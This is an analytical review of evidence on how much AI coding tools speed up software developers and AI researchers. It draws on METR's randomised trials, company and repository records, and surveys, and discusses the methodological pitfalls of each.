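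The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. They also had some idea of where AI would help, but they were far too optimistic about how much it would help on all the tasks. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, with forecast savings of at least a third. It slowed them down more on tasks where they expected less help.

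One reason for the error is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A developer who finished a bug fix in 90 minutes with AI had to guess how long it would have taken without it. People may also mistake ease for speed. They may remember an agent writing a page of code in a few seconds but forget the time they spent checking and correcting it, which comes in small pieces. The trial did not test these explanations.

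METR (2025), in an article on how it presented the trial, says it considered making the perception gap the headline finding. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but stays far from what developers believed. METR also expects the gap to apply in more settings than the slowdown, because working in a familiar codebase can change how much AI helps, while imagining work without AI is difficult in any job.

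On average, the developers in the trial mistook a slowdown for a speedup, even though they were experienced, had just used the tools for many hours and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

But it would be wrong to correct other surveys by subtracting 40 percentage points, because that figure is an average over 16 people doing one kind of work. The error could be smaller, larger or reversed elsewhere. The trial also tested beliefs about time, so it gives little evidence about whether people misjudge the value of their work. METR still thinks questionnaires can be useful if researchers word them carefully and combine them with records of how people spend their time.

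### Was the sample too small?

METR randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without AI. Each of the 16 developers worked both ways, so differences in skill between them mostly cancel out. Sixteen developers is a small sample, but the main estimate's precision comes from the number of tasks.

Even so, the interval only just excludes zero, and it became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues also allowed for chance in which developers took part. The trial is strong evidence that AI did not give these developers the large speedup expected, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. It can't establish the average effect of AI on programmers in general, however many tasks it included.

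### Did they need more practice?

Critics also argued that the developers were still learning to use the tools well. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, suggested that AI coding tools take much longer to master than people expect. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, gave Willison several reasons to doubt that inexperience with the tools was the main cause of the slowdown. Some earlier trials had found speedups among people who had no more experience with their tools than METR's developers had. More than 90% of METR's developers had used chat assistants, and Cursor closely resembles an editor that most of them already knew. METR had also told the expert forecasters that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor, when the true figure was 44%, and they still predicted a large speedup.

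The trial's data show little sign that developers got better at using AI with practice. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks hardly changed the result. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor.

The evidence on longer experience comes from two people. In the original analysis, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience took about 25% less time with AI. After publication, another developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that person down, and the estimated speedup for the two together is roughly zero. Rush agrees that the trial can't rule out skills that people acquire only after hundreds of hours.

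Some habits may help. According to The Decoder (2025), Quentin Anthony, a participant whom AI did speed up, recommends starting new chats often, choosing models for their particular strengths and setting firm limits on time spent with AI. A time limit would have helped the developer who spent an hour on a failed attempt.

A new trial with very experienced AI users would have a different problem, because people who rely on AI every day may get worse at working without it. The measured speedup would then rise even if they worked no faster with AI than before.

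### Did the choice of tasks or the experiment itself distort the result?

Because developers defined tasks before the coin flip, they could not choose to use AI on the harder ones. But the tasks still differed from their usual work. Developers said the tasks were ordinary but on the short side, and the trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. It is unclear which way this biased the result, because short, well-defined tasks suit AI but experts also do them quickly.

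The slowdown also doesn't appear to come from developers skipping the no-AI tasks they found tedious, which would have left the harder ones in the AI group. They failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. They deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because a task proved too hard, and said the AI rule was not the reason.

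People who depended heavily on AI may have stayed out of the trial. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again because they did not want to work without AI.

The trial offers little support for the more favourable explanation that AI slowed developers because it led them to do more thorough work. Developers added 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code is not necessarily better. Those who thought AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown.

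Taking part in an experiment may also have led developers to overuse AI. Newman reports that only 70 of the 246 tasks came from developers who described their use of AI as normal. The rest came from developers who were experimenting with it or using it as much as possible. AI slowed the normal users down less, but it did not speed them up. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on overuse unclear.

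METR paid developers by the hour, which gave them no financial reason to finish quickly. It chose hourly pay because a bonus for each completed task might have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards. METR expected hourly pay to have little effect on how they worked.

### How far the result applies

Becker and colleagues agree that the setting was unusual. They do not claim that AI slows down most developers, and they say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

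AI research includes both kinds of work. An engineer maintaining a company's large, long-lived training code is in a similar position to the trial's developers. A researcher writing a small, single-use experiment needs to know less about existing code and can accept lower standards. Newman thinks that AI is better suited to tasks like coding a small training experiment, and that this may partly explain why some employees of AI companies report large gains.

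The result also reflects the tools of early 2025. The trial ran from February to June, but developers completed most of the tasks in February and March, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to Newman, none of the developers had adopted the coding agents Claude Code or Codex. METR repeated the trial with newer tools later that year and thought developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026.

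## The repeat trial and why control groups became hard to keep

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to measure how newer AI tools affected developers. The estimates suggest that AI was now saving them some time, but METR considers the data unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the main problem was that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

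### What the second trial found

The repeat trial used the same method. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they had a median of ten years' experience and contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories (collections of project code). The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

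| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

A negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI. METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the trial, people claimed online that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That claim overstates the result, because the figure comes from only ten developers and its interval includes a slowdown of 9%.

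The change between the trials is larger than chance alone would usually produce, which suggests AI had become more helpful to this kind of developer. But the ten who returned were the ones still willing to do half their tasks without AI for a third of the pay, so they may not represent the original 16.

The estimate for new developers fits less well with the usual explanation of the first trial's result, that AI helps less in large, mature projects that people know well. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, yet the group's estimated gain was lower. However, the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

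METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The estimates alone don't support a claim that strong, since both intervals include zero. In its fuller account, METR bases its belief that AI was helping more by early 2026 on conversations with participants, and calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### The missing developers and tasks

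A growing share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose. One developer from the first trial wanted to help update the result but was torn about giving up AI to do so. The repeat trial therefore lacked many of the developers who expected the most from AI. This matters for estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, because staff at AI companies are often heavy users too.

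Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, not wanting to risk the slow version even though it would have paid ten times as much at $50 an hour. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

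METR thinks that developers held back mainly because they expected more from AI than before, and that the lower pay probably contributed. The trial cannot separate the two causes because expectations rose and pay fell at the same time.

Some of this selection had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on the LessWrong website's code describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. The 19% slowdown may therefore leave out some of the work that AI helped with most.

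### How missing tasks hide a speedup

To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30.

| | Hours without AI | Hours saved by AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 100 | 3.5 + 18 = 21.5 | 21.5% |
| 80 tasks, after developers withhold 20 that AI helps most | 80 | 3.5 + 6 = 9.5 | 11.9% |

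The developers nearly halve the measured effect by withholding a fifth of the tasks. The random assignment still works, and 11.9% is correct for the 80 tasks in the trial. But it understates the effect across all of the developers' work, and collecting more tasks in the same way would not correct that.

Developers who refuse to take part add to the error. If they make up a quarter of all developers, and AI would have saved them 50% of their time, the true average saving across everyone is about 29%, but the trial would still measure about 12%.

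METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It also notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

The lower-bound argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some support for this, since AI slowed developers down less on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

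### Problems after the coin flip

Developers who withhold tasks do so before the random assignment. Other problems arose after assignment and can make the comparison misleading even for the tasks in the trial.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR told them not to use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. This can make AI seem to save less time than it does. Suppose a developer has ten tasks to do without AI, of which eight would take an hour each and two would take five hours each, for an average of 1.8 hours. If AI halves the time for every task, ten similar tasks with AI average 0.9 hours. But if the developer gives up on the two long tasks without AI, the remaining eight average one hour, and AI seems to save only 10% instead of 50%. METR's adjustment for forecast time would remove much of this error if the developer had expected the two tasks to be long, but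 not if they turned out to be unexpectedly hard.

Agents also made the reported times unreliable. A developer might run three agents on three tasks for 90 minutes, when each task would have taken an hour by hand. If the developer reports 90 minutes for every task, AI seems to make the work 50% slower, even though three hours' work was done in 90 minutes. Developers could avoid this by reporting only the minutes they spent actively working on each task, but few people track their attention that closely.

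Some developers also said that their finished work differed in quality with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the times compared were not always for equivalent work. Others had begun to choose tasks that suited agents, so the time saved may not match the value gained. METR judged all these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

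Participants in the control group can also use AI despite being told not to, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. If AI cuts task time by 20% and 30% of the control group secretly uses it, the trial will measure a cut of about 15%.

### An outside reanalysis

METR published the data, which let others check whether AI helped some tasks and people much more than others. If it did, leaving out the ones it helped most could hide a large effect. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, began by estimating the effect across the whole sample and found that AI cut task time by about 6%.

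TFD then divided the tasks using forecasts that developers made before the random assignment. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks that developers expected to take at least an hour longer without it, and about 5% on the rest. This is consistent with developers knowing roughly where AI helps. However, TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose a threshold that produced a large difference, so the gap is probably somewhat exaggerated.

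To compare developers, TFD used a statistical model that estimates a separate effect for each one but pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. The largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%.

TFD also makes a rough guess at what the trial would have found without selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers were missing, that the missing tasks resemble those with large predicted savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one whom AI helped most. The result is a time saving of about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25x. TFD deliberately chooses values that favour a large speedup, gives no confidence intervals, and does not offer the figure as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, since the people who stayed away may gain more from AI than anyone who took part.

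Simple arithmetic also helps show how large a speedup selection could have hidden. Suppose the work missing from the trial would have taken as many hours without AI as the work in it. If AI had made developers twice as fast overall, it would have had to save 94% of the time on the missing half, a speedup of about 17x. Developers do report savings close to that on individual tasks, and one expected to spend 2 hours instead of 20, but it would be surprising if half of all their work was like this. Selection could easily turn a speedup of 1.25x into a measured 1.06x, but it is less likely to have hidden one of 2x or more unless the timing errors were also large.

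### Other ways to run a trial

METR proposed several replacements for its design, including a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. Developers who refuse to give up AI for months might accept a few days without it, and might then submit all their work. The drawbacks are the higher pay and a narrower range of work, because a few days is too short for a large project. Developers would also know that the week is unusual and may put off tedious tasks until it ends.

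Another option is to give everyone the same task, as the Upwork and Google trials did. Participants then cannot withhold the tasks that AI helps with most, and researchers can grade all the results by one standard. But *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that assigned tasks do not show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs. Assigned tasks are also usually unfamiliar, so participants lack the deep project knowledge that may have made AI less useful in METR's first trial.

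METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. But METR expects even more people to refuse to take part, since the control group would lose AI completely.

This design also gives less precise results, because it no longer compares each developer with themselves. Suppose METR split 57 developers into two equal groups, and the time they typically take for similar work varies by about 50% from person to person. Those differences alone would create a margin of error of about ±26 percentage points, enough to hide most of the effects that earlier trials found.

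An employer can avoid some of these problems by first removing everyone's access to AI tools, as the Indian IT services company did for its one-day trial. This allows a large control group, although people could still fail to attend, and a day of set exercises is very different from a normal job.

Researchers can sometimes use outside events to make comparisons without recruiting volunteers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* mentions studies that used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to compare work with and without it. Such events are rare, and studies of a ban from the time of chat assistants cannot measure the effect of today's agents.

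### Trials without an AI-free group

Researchers can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by estimating how long the work would have taken without it. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes having engineers complete a fixed set of tasks with the latest AI and comparing their times with estimates for a person without it. One example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might take 80 hours without AI. For 50 tasks that average an hour each with AI, the post estimates a cost of about $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as AI research.

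The method's weakness is that it relies on a time estimate that the study's measurements can't check. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours, the true speedup is half the reported one. The method is better suited to tracking change, because if the estimates stay fixed, a mistake in them affects every model equally and a comparison between two models can still be accurate.

METR has since tested a design that compares models directly. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

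Everyone in the pilot had a capable AI model, which removed the main reason developers gave for refusing to take part. The task is also closer to AI research than most tasks in earlier trials. But 1.8x is the newer model's advantage over the older one, so the pilot cannot show how much faster either group was than people with no AI. It also covers a single task with an easily measured goal. A researcher who has to choose the goal, or wait days for a training run, might gain much less from the newer model.

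METR does not appear to have published another trial with a group working without AI since February 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June instead lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling.

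## What code repositories and company records show

Studies of public repositories and company records compare developers' output before and after they started using AI. They use code that people wrote anyway, so developers don't have to give up AI to be included. Most of these studies find that adopters submit more code, and coding agents bring larger gains than autocomplete. The gains in released software are much smaller.

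The main weakness of this evidence is that developers chose whether and when to use AI. A developer who starts using an agent in March may also have started a big project that month, and the effects of the two are hard to separate using the records.

### How much public code AI writes

Some agents leave traces by signing their commits (saved sets of changes to code) or giving their work a recognisable name. METR put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4% in early 2026, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) put its share of public commits above 5%. Both figures cover only one tool, and developers often commit an agent's work under their own names.

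A classifier can also detect AI-written code that isn't labelled as such. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained one to recognise AI-written functions in Python, the main language of AI research, and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in public AI research and development repositories by the end of the period it covered. The sample included 1,278 repositories from 179 prominent AI developers, but most of the leading companies' work is private.

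None of these shares measures how much AI speeds up development. If AI writes 29% of a developer's functions, the developer may be finishing much more work, or doing the same work in the same time with less typing. The shares of AI-written code that Anthropic and other companies publish have the same limitation.

### How records can show an effect

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output among developers who adopt AI with the change among colleagues who don't. If adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while their colleagues go from 10 to 12, adopters' output grew by a factor of 1.5 and their colleagues' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or 1.25x. Comparing only the final figures, 30 and 12, would attribute to AI a gap that mostly existed before adoption.

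Comparing adopters with their colleagues gives the right estimate only if the adopters' output would, without AI, have grown as fast as their colleagues' did. Researchers check whether the two groups' output grew at similar rates before adoption. That check can't detect a change that begins in the same week as the AI use, such as a new project or a decision to work longer hours.

As another check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI program for packaging software. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits months later. Docker may help, but some of that rise probably reflects people adopting tools when they are busy. The equivalent figure for interactive coding agents was 109%, too large for this bias alone to explain.

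Hidden AI use biases the result the other way. If some supposed non-users use AI privately, their output rises too and the estimated effect shrinks.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed company study. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, and gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

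Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the first month in which their output had doubled. Spending on Claude Code rose much faster, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

How much of the doubling AI caused depends heavily on the comparison:

| Estimate | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw change, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09x |
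| Change within each developer after adoption, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72x |
| The same, compared with colleagues in the same month | 1.46x |
| Average effect after adoption, compared only with colleagues who had not yet adopted | 1.14x to 1.18x |

He and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.46x. The estimates in the last row come from two methods designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they count the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

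That is plausible, but the 1.46x estimate also has a weakness. Only about 12% of extra output appeared when a developer first used AI. The rest of the estimate comes from a link between a developer's output and the amount of AI-written code they had accumulated, but productive developers accumulate code faster whatever makes them productive. The records are good evidence that AI raised output at this company, but much weaker evidence that output rose by half.

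Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The longer pull requests may still be padded, since AI tends to write wordy code, and the researchers could not measure what the extra code achieved.

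The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on large projects they knew well, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology. Junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts. Managers gained most, at 86%, perhaps because many had written little code before.

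This was close to an ideal setting for AI, with unlimited access to tools, many new repositories and pressure from leadership. He and his colleagues suggest reading their estimates as an upper bound for a typical company.

### Other employers

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that made Cursor's agent their default. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), these companies merged 39% more pull requests than similar companies that had not made it their default. The analysis covered tens of thousands of developers, but it compared only 24 organisations with eight others, so one or two unusual companies could change the result considerably.

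A later project by Sarkar and Cursor followed 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi writes on Cursor's website that weekly messages to the AI rose 44% per user. This shows that people used the tool more, but doesn't directly measure what they produced.

He and colleagues also summarise two studies of GitHub Copilot. In one, 16,223 Microsoft engineers completed about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in other weeks. Some of this difference must arise because engineers use coding tools more when they have a lot of code to write. The other study, of a public-sector organisation, found no significant change.

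### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's private records of who used Copilot. They studied autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 so many developers used AI without leaving a public trace that a same-year comparison group would have included many of them. As a result, the estimate could also reflect anything else that changed between the two years.

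The table gives the effect on several kinds of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, once the first burst of experimentation had passed:

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
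| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3x |

The often-quoted 180% rise in commits is the same result as the 2.8x figure. It adds up estimates for different groups of people, some from 2022 and some from 2025, so it isn't a change observed in the same developers as they went from no AI to all three tools.

It is also an average of individual percentages. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but the two together produce only 13% more. This matters because the least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. The 62% figure is probably the better guide to full-time professionals.

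The 11% rise in pull requests with autocomplete is lower than the 26% from Cui and colleagues' randomised trials, but it falls within the trials' confidence interval.

The gains also seem to depend on the AI model. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits declined and levelled off during mid-2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the effect of interactive agents grew more because of better models than because of practice. A study by He and colleagues could not separate these two causes at their company. When they tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

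### Where the output goes

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, such as checking, coordination or design. If AI multiplies one stage's output by *G* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

[*θG*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly each stage depends on the one before, and *σ* is how easily extra material can make up for missing effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data is *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Applying the formula four more times predicts 1.09 times as many releases, and the measured figure was 1.10.

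With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. This resembles Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a job limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The researchers chose the two values to match these same figures, so the close fit isn't independent support for the model. Interactive agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from lines of code alone, probably because they help at later stages too. Autonomous agents clearly exceeded the prediction only for pull requests, which they create themselves.

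Review is one place where He and colleagues could watch work pile up. Total pull requests at their company rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
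| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. Delays across the company eased in 2026, but only because more changes skipped careful human review. The queue for careful review never returned to its earlier speed.

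Public AI research repositories show a weaker version of this pattern. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

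The records show less about what happens between review and release. Developers may be using the extra code for experiments and side projects that they never meant to publish. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The gain also differs by tool, with releases rising 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among Codex users.

More software is reaching the public, but it has not attracted more use. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents spread. New Chrome extensions have more than doubled since 2023, and the number of new Android apps is rising after a long decline. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps and extensions received in their first three months. The totals were flat for iPhone and Android and falling for Chrome.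 The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps, even good ones. Neither explanation applies much to an AI laboratory, whose engineers write most of their code for colleagues. The delays in review are more relevant, because a laboratory also has to check code before relying on it.

### Whether quality fell

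Code that fails quickly should lead to more reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that were reverts. People who submitted AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the following week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, because they were busier overall. Sarkar's study likewise found no significant rise in reverts, and bug fixes made up a smaller share of the work.

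Damage that takes longer to appear is harder to rule out. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers as the company study, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. According to a summary on daily.dev, development sped up only briefly, while the code showed lasting increases in complexity and in warnings from automatic checkers. The analysis suggests that these problems later slowed the projects down.

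The two sets of results are compatible because teams revert changes that break something right away, but rarely ones that make the program a little harder to understand. Borg and colleagues' experiment did not find AI-assisted code harder for new people to extend, though it tested only one follow-up task. The records from He and colleagues cover less than a year of heavy agent use and contain no data on outages or on how hard the code is to maintain.

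### How long the work would have taken by hand

Epoch AI tried to measure uplift at an AI company from public code. OpenAI develops its Codex agent in an open repository, and Epoch examined the work of 41 core contributors from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate, divided it among the days on which the contributor had worked on the change, and added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

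| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours of work by hand | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer could do 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so those days suggest substantial help from AI. They are still uncommon. Even in the latest quarter, three out of four days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work. The jump in early 2026 followed the release of much stronger coding models, but the repository data alone can't show that they caused it.

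Epoch calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. The figures therefore resemble new-task uplift, which Cadillac tasks can inflate. The hour estimates are also uncertain. On the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The method may also attribute work to too few days, since a contributor might plan a change on Monday and Tuesday but commit it all on Wednesday.

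Reports of single projects, such as an engineer using agents to rewrite a large program in another language, are an even weaker basis for estimating average uplift. People tend to write about the rewrites that succeed. Rewrites also suit AI unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do and gives the agent something to test against. The engineer has to guess how long the work would have taken by hand, and without AI the company might have kept the old code.

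## What developers and researchers report in surveys

Code records show only how much people produced, but surveys let researchers ask what the work was worth. Most developers and scientists surveyed say that AI helps, but the size of the gain they report depends heavily on the question. When METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, the same people reported a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value.

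### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's own contacts, and paid about 70% of them. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for 7 months.

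No large survey outside the AI companies appears to cover only machine learning researchers. METR's survey comes closest, because more than half of its respondents were researchers, academics or PhD students, though some of them may not work on AI.

The speed question asked how AI changed the time that tasks take. The value questions asked about work that the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. METR put these in three ways:

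- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

Someone whose work is twice as valuable with AI should answer "two months" to the months question, "about two" to the copies question and "one half" to the fraction question. METR designed the months and fraction questions to be equivalent, yet the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, because dividing one person's job among several people is inefficient, but it saw no clear sign of this. Some of the spread between 1.4x and 2x therefore seems to come from how the questions were worded.

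METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher than those about value, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. It was surprised that the gap was not larger, since one such task can multiply a week's speed figure while adding little value.

METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and future. The median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, but it is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, even though AI was slowing them down. The match suggests that people remember their beliefs fairly well, but it doesn't show that those beliefs were right.

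METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may know about the perception gap and correct for it, or they may overcorrect. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that AI helps with. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that everyone else's answers are too high. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a different method and got much larger numbers, with time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven staff members, but only on tasks they did with Claude Code.

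### Tenfold gains and 29% of a salary

Seven people claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR looked at each case:

- Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.
- Two described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.
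- Two gave too little information to judge.

METR did not confirm any tenfold gain in value, though it relied on its own judgement and could see finished work in only two cases.

As another test of such claims, METR asked respondents how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29% of their estimated salary. This is consistent with a belief in large gains, but METR calls it weak evidence. METR did not know respondents' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay.

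The answers would be hard to interpret even with accurate salaries. An employee who produces twice as much rarely earns twice as much, so the tools could be worth far more to the employer than to the employee. People may also pay to avoid tedious work even if AI doesn't make them faster. METR suggests asking employers instead and making the choice real by taking away some people's access for a month.

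METR also checked whether people's answers were consistent with each other. It removed 10 of the 359 responses because they had many problems, most often impossible accounts of how people divided their working time. Only about a third of respondents triggered no warnings. Filtering the answers more or less strictly does not change most of METR's main results, but it can change the 3x median for speed.

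### Seven hours a week in science

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

That is a much smaller gain than METR's respondents reported. If a scientist works 40 hours a week and would have needed 47 to do the same work without AI, the speedup is about 1.18x. A 3x speedup would mean doing work in 40 hours that would have taken 120 without AI, a saving of 80 hours. Some of the difference must come from who was surveyed, since METR's sample included many programmers who use agents heavily. Asking about hours saved probably also lowers the estimate, because few people would think to answer that they saved 80 hours last week.

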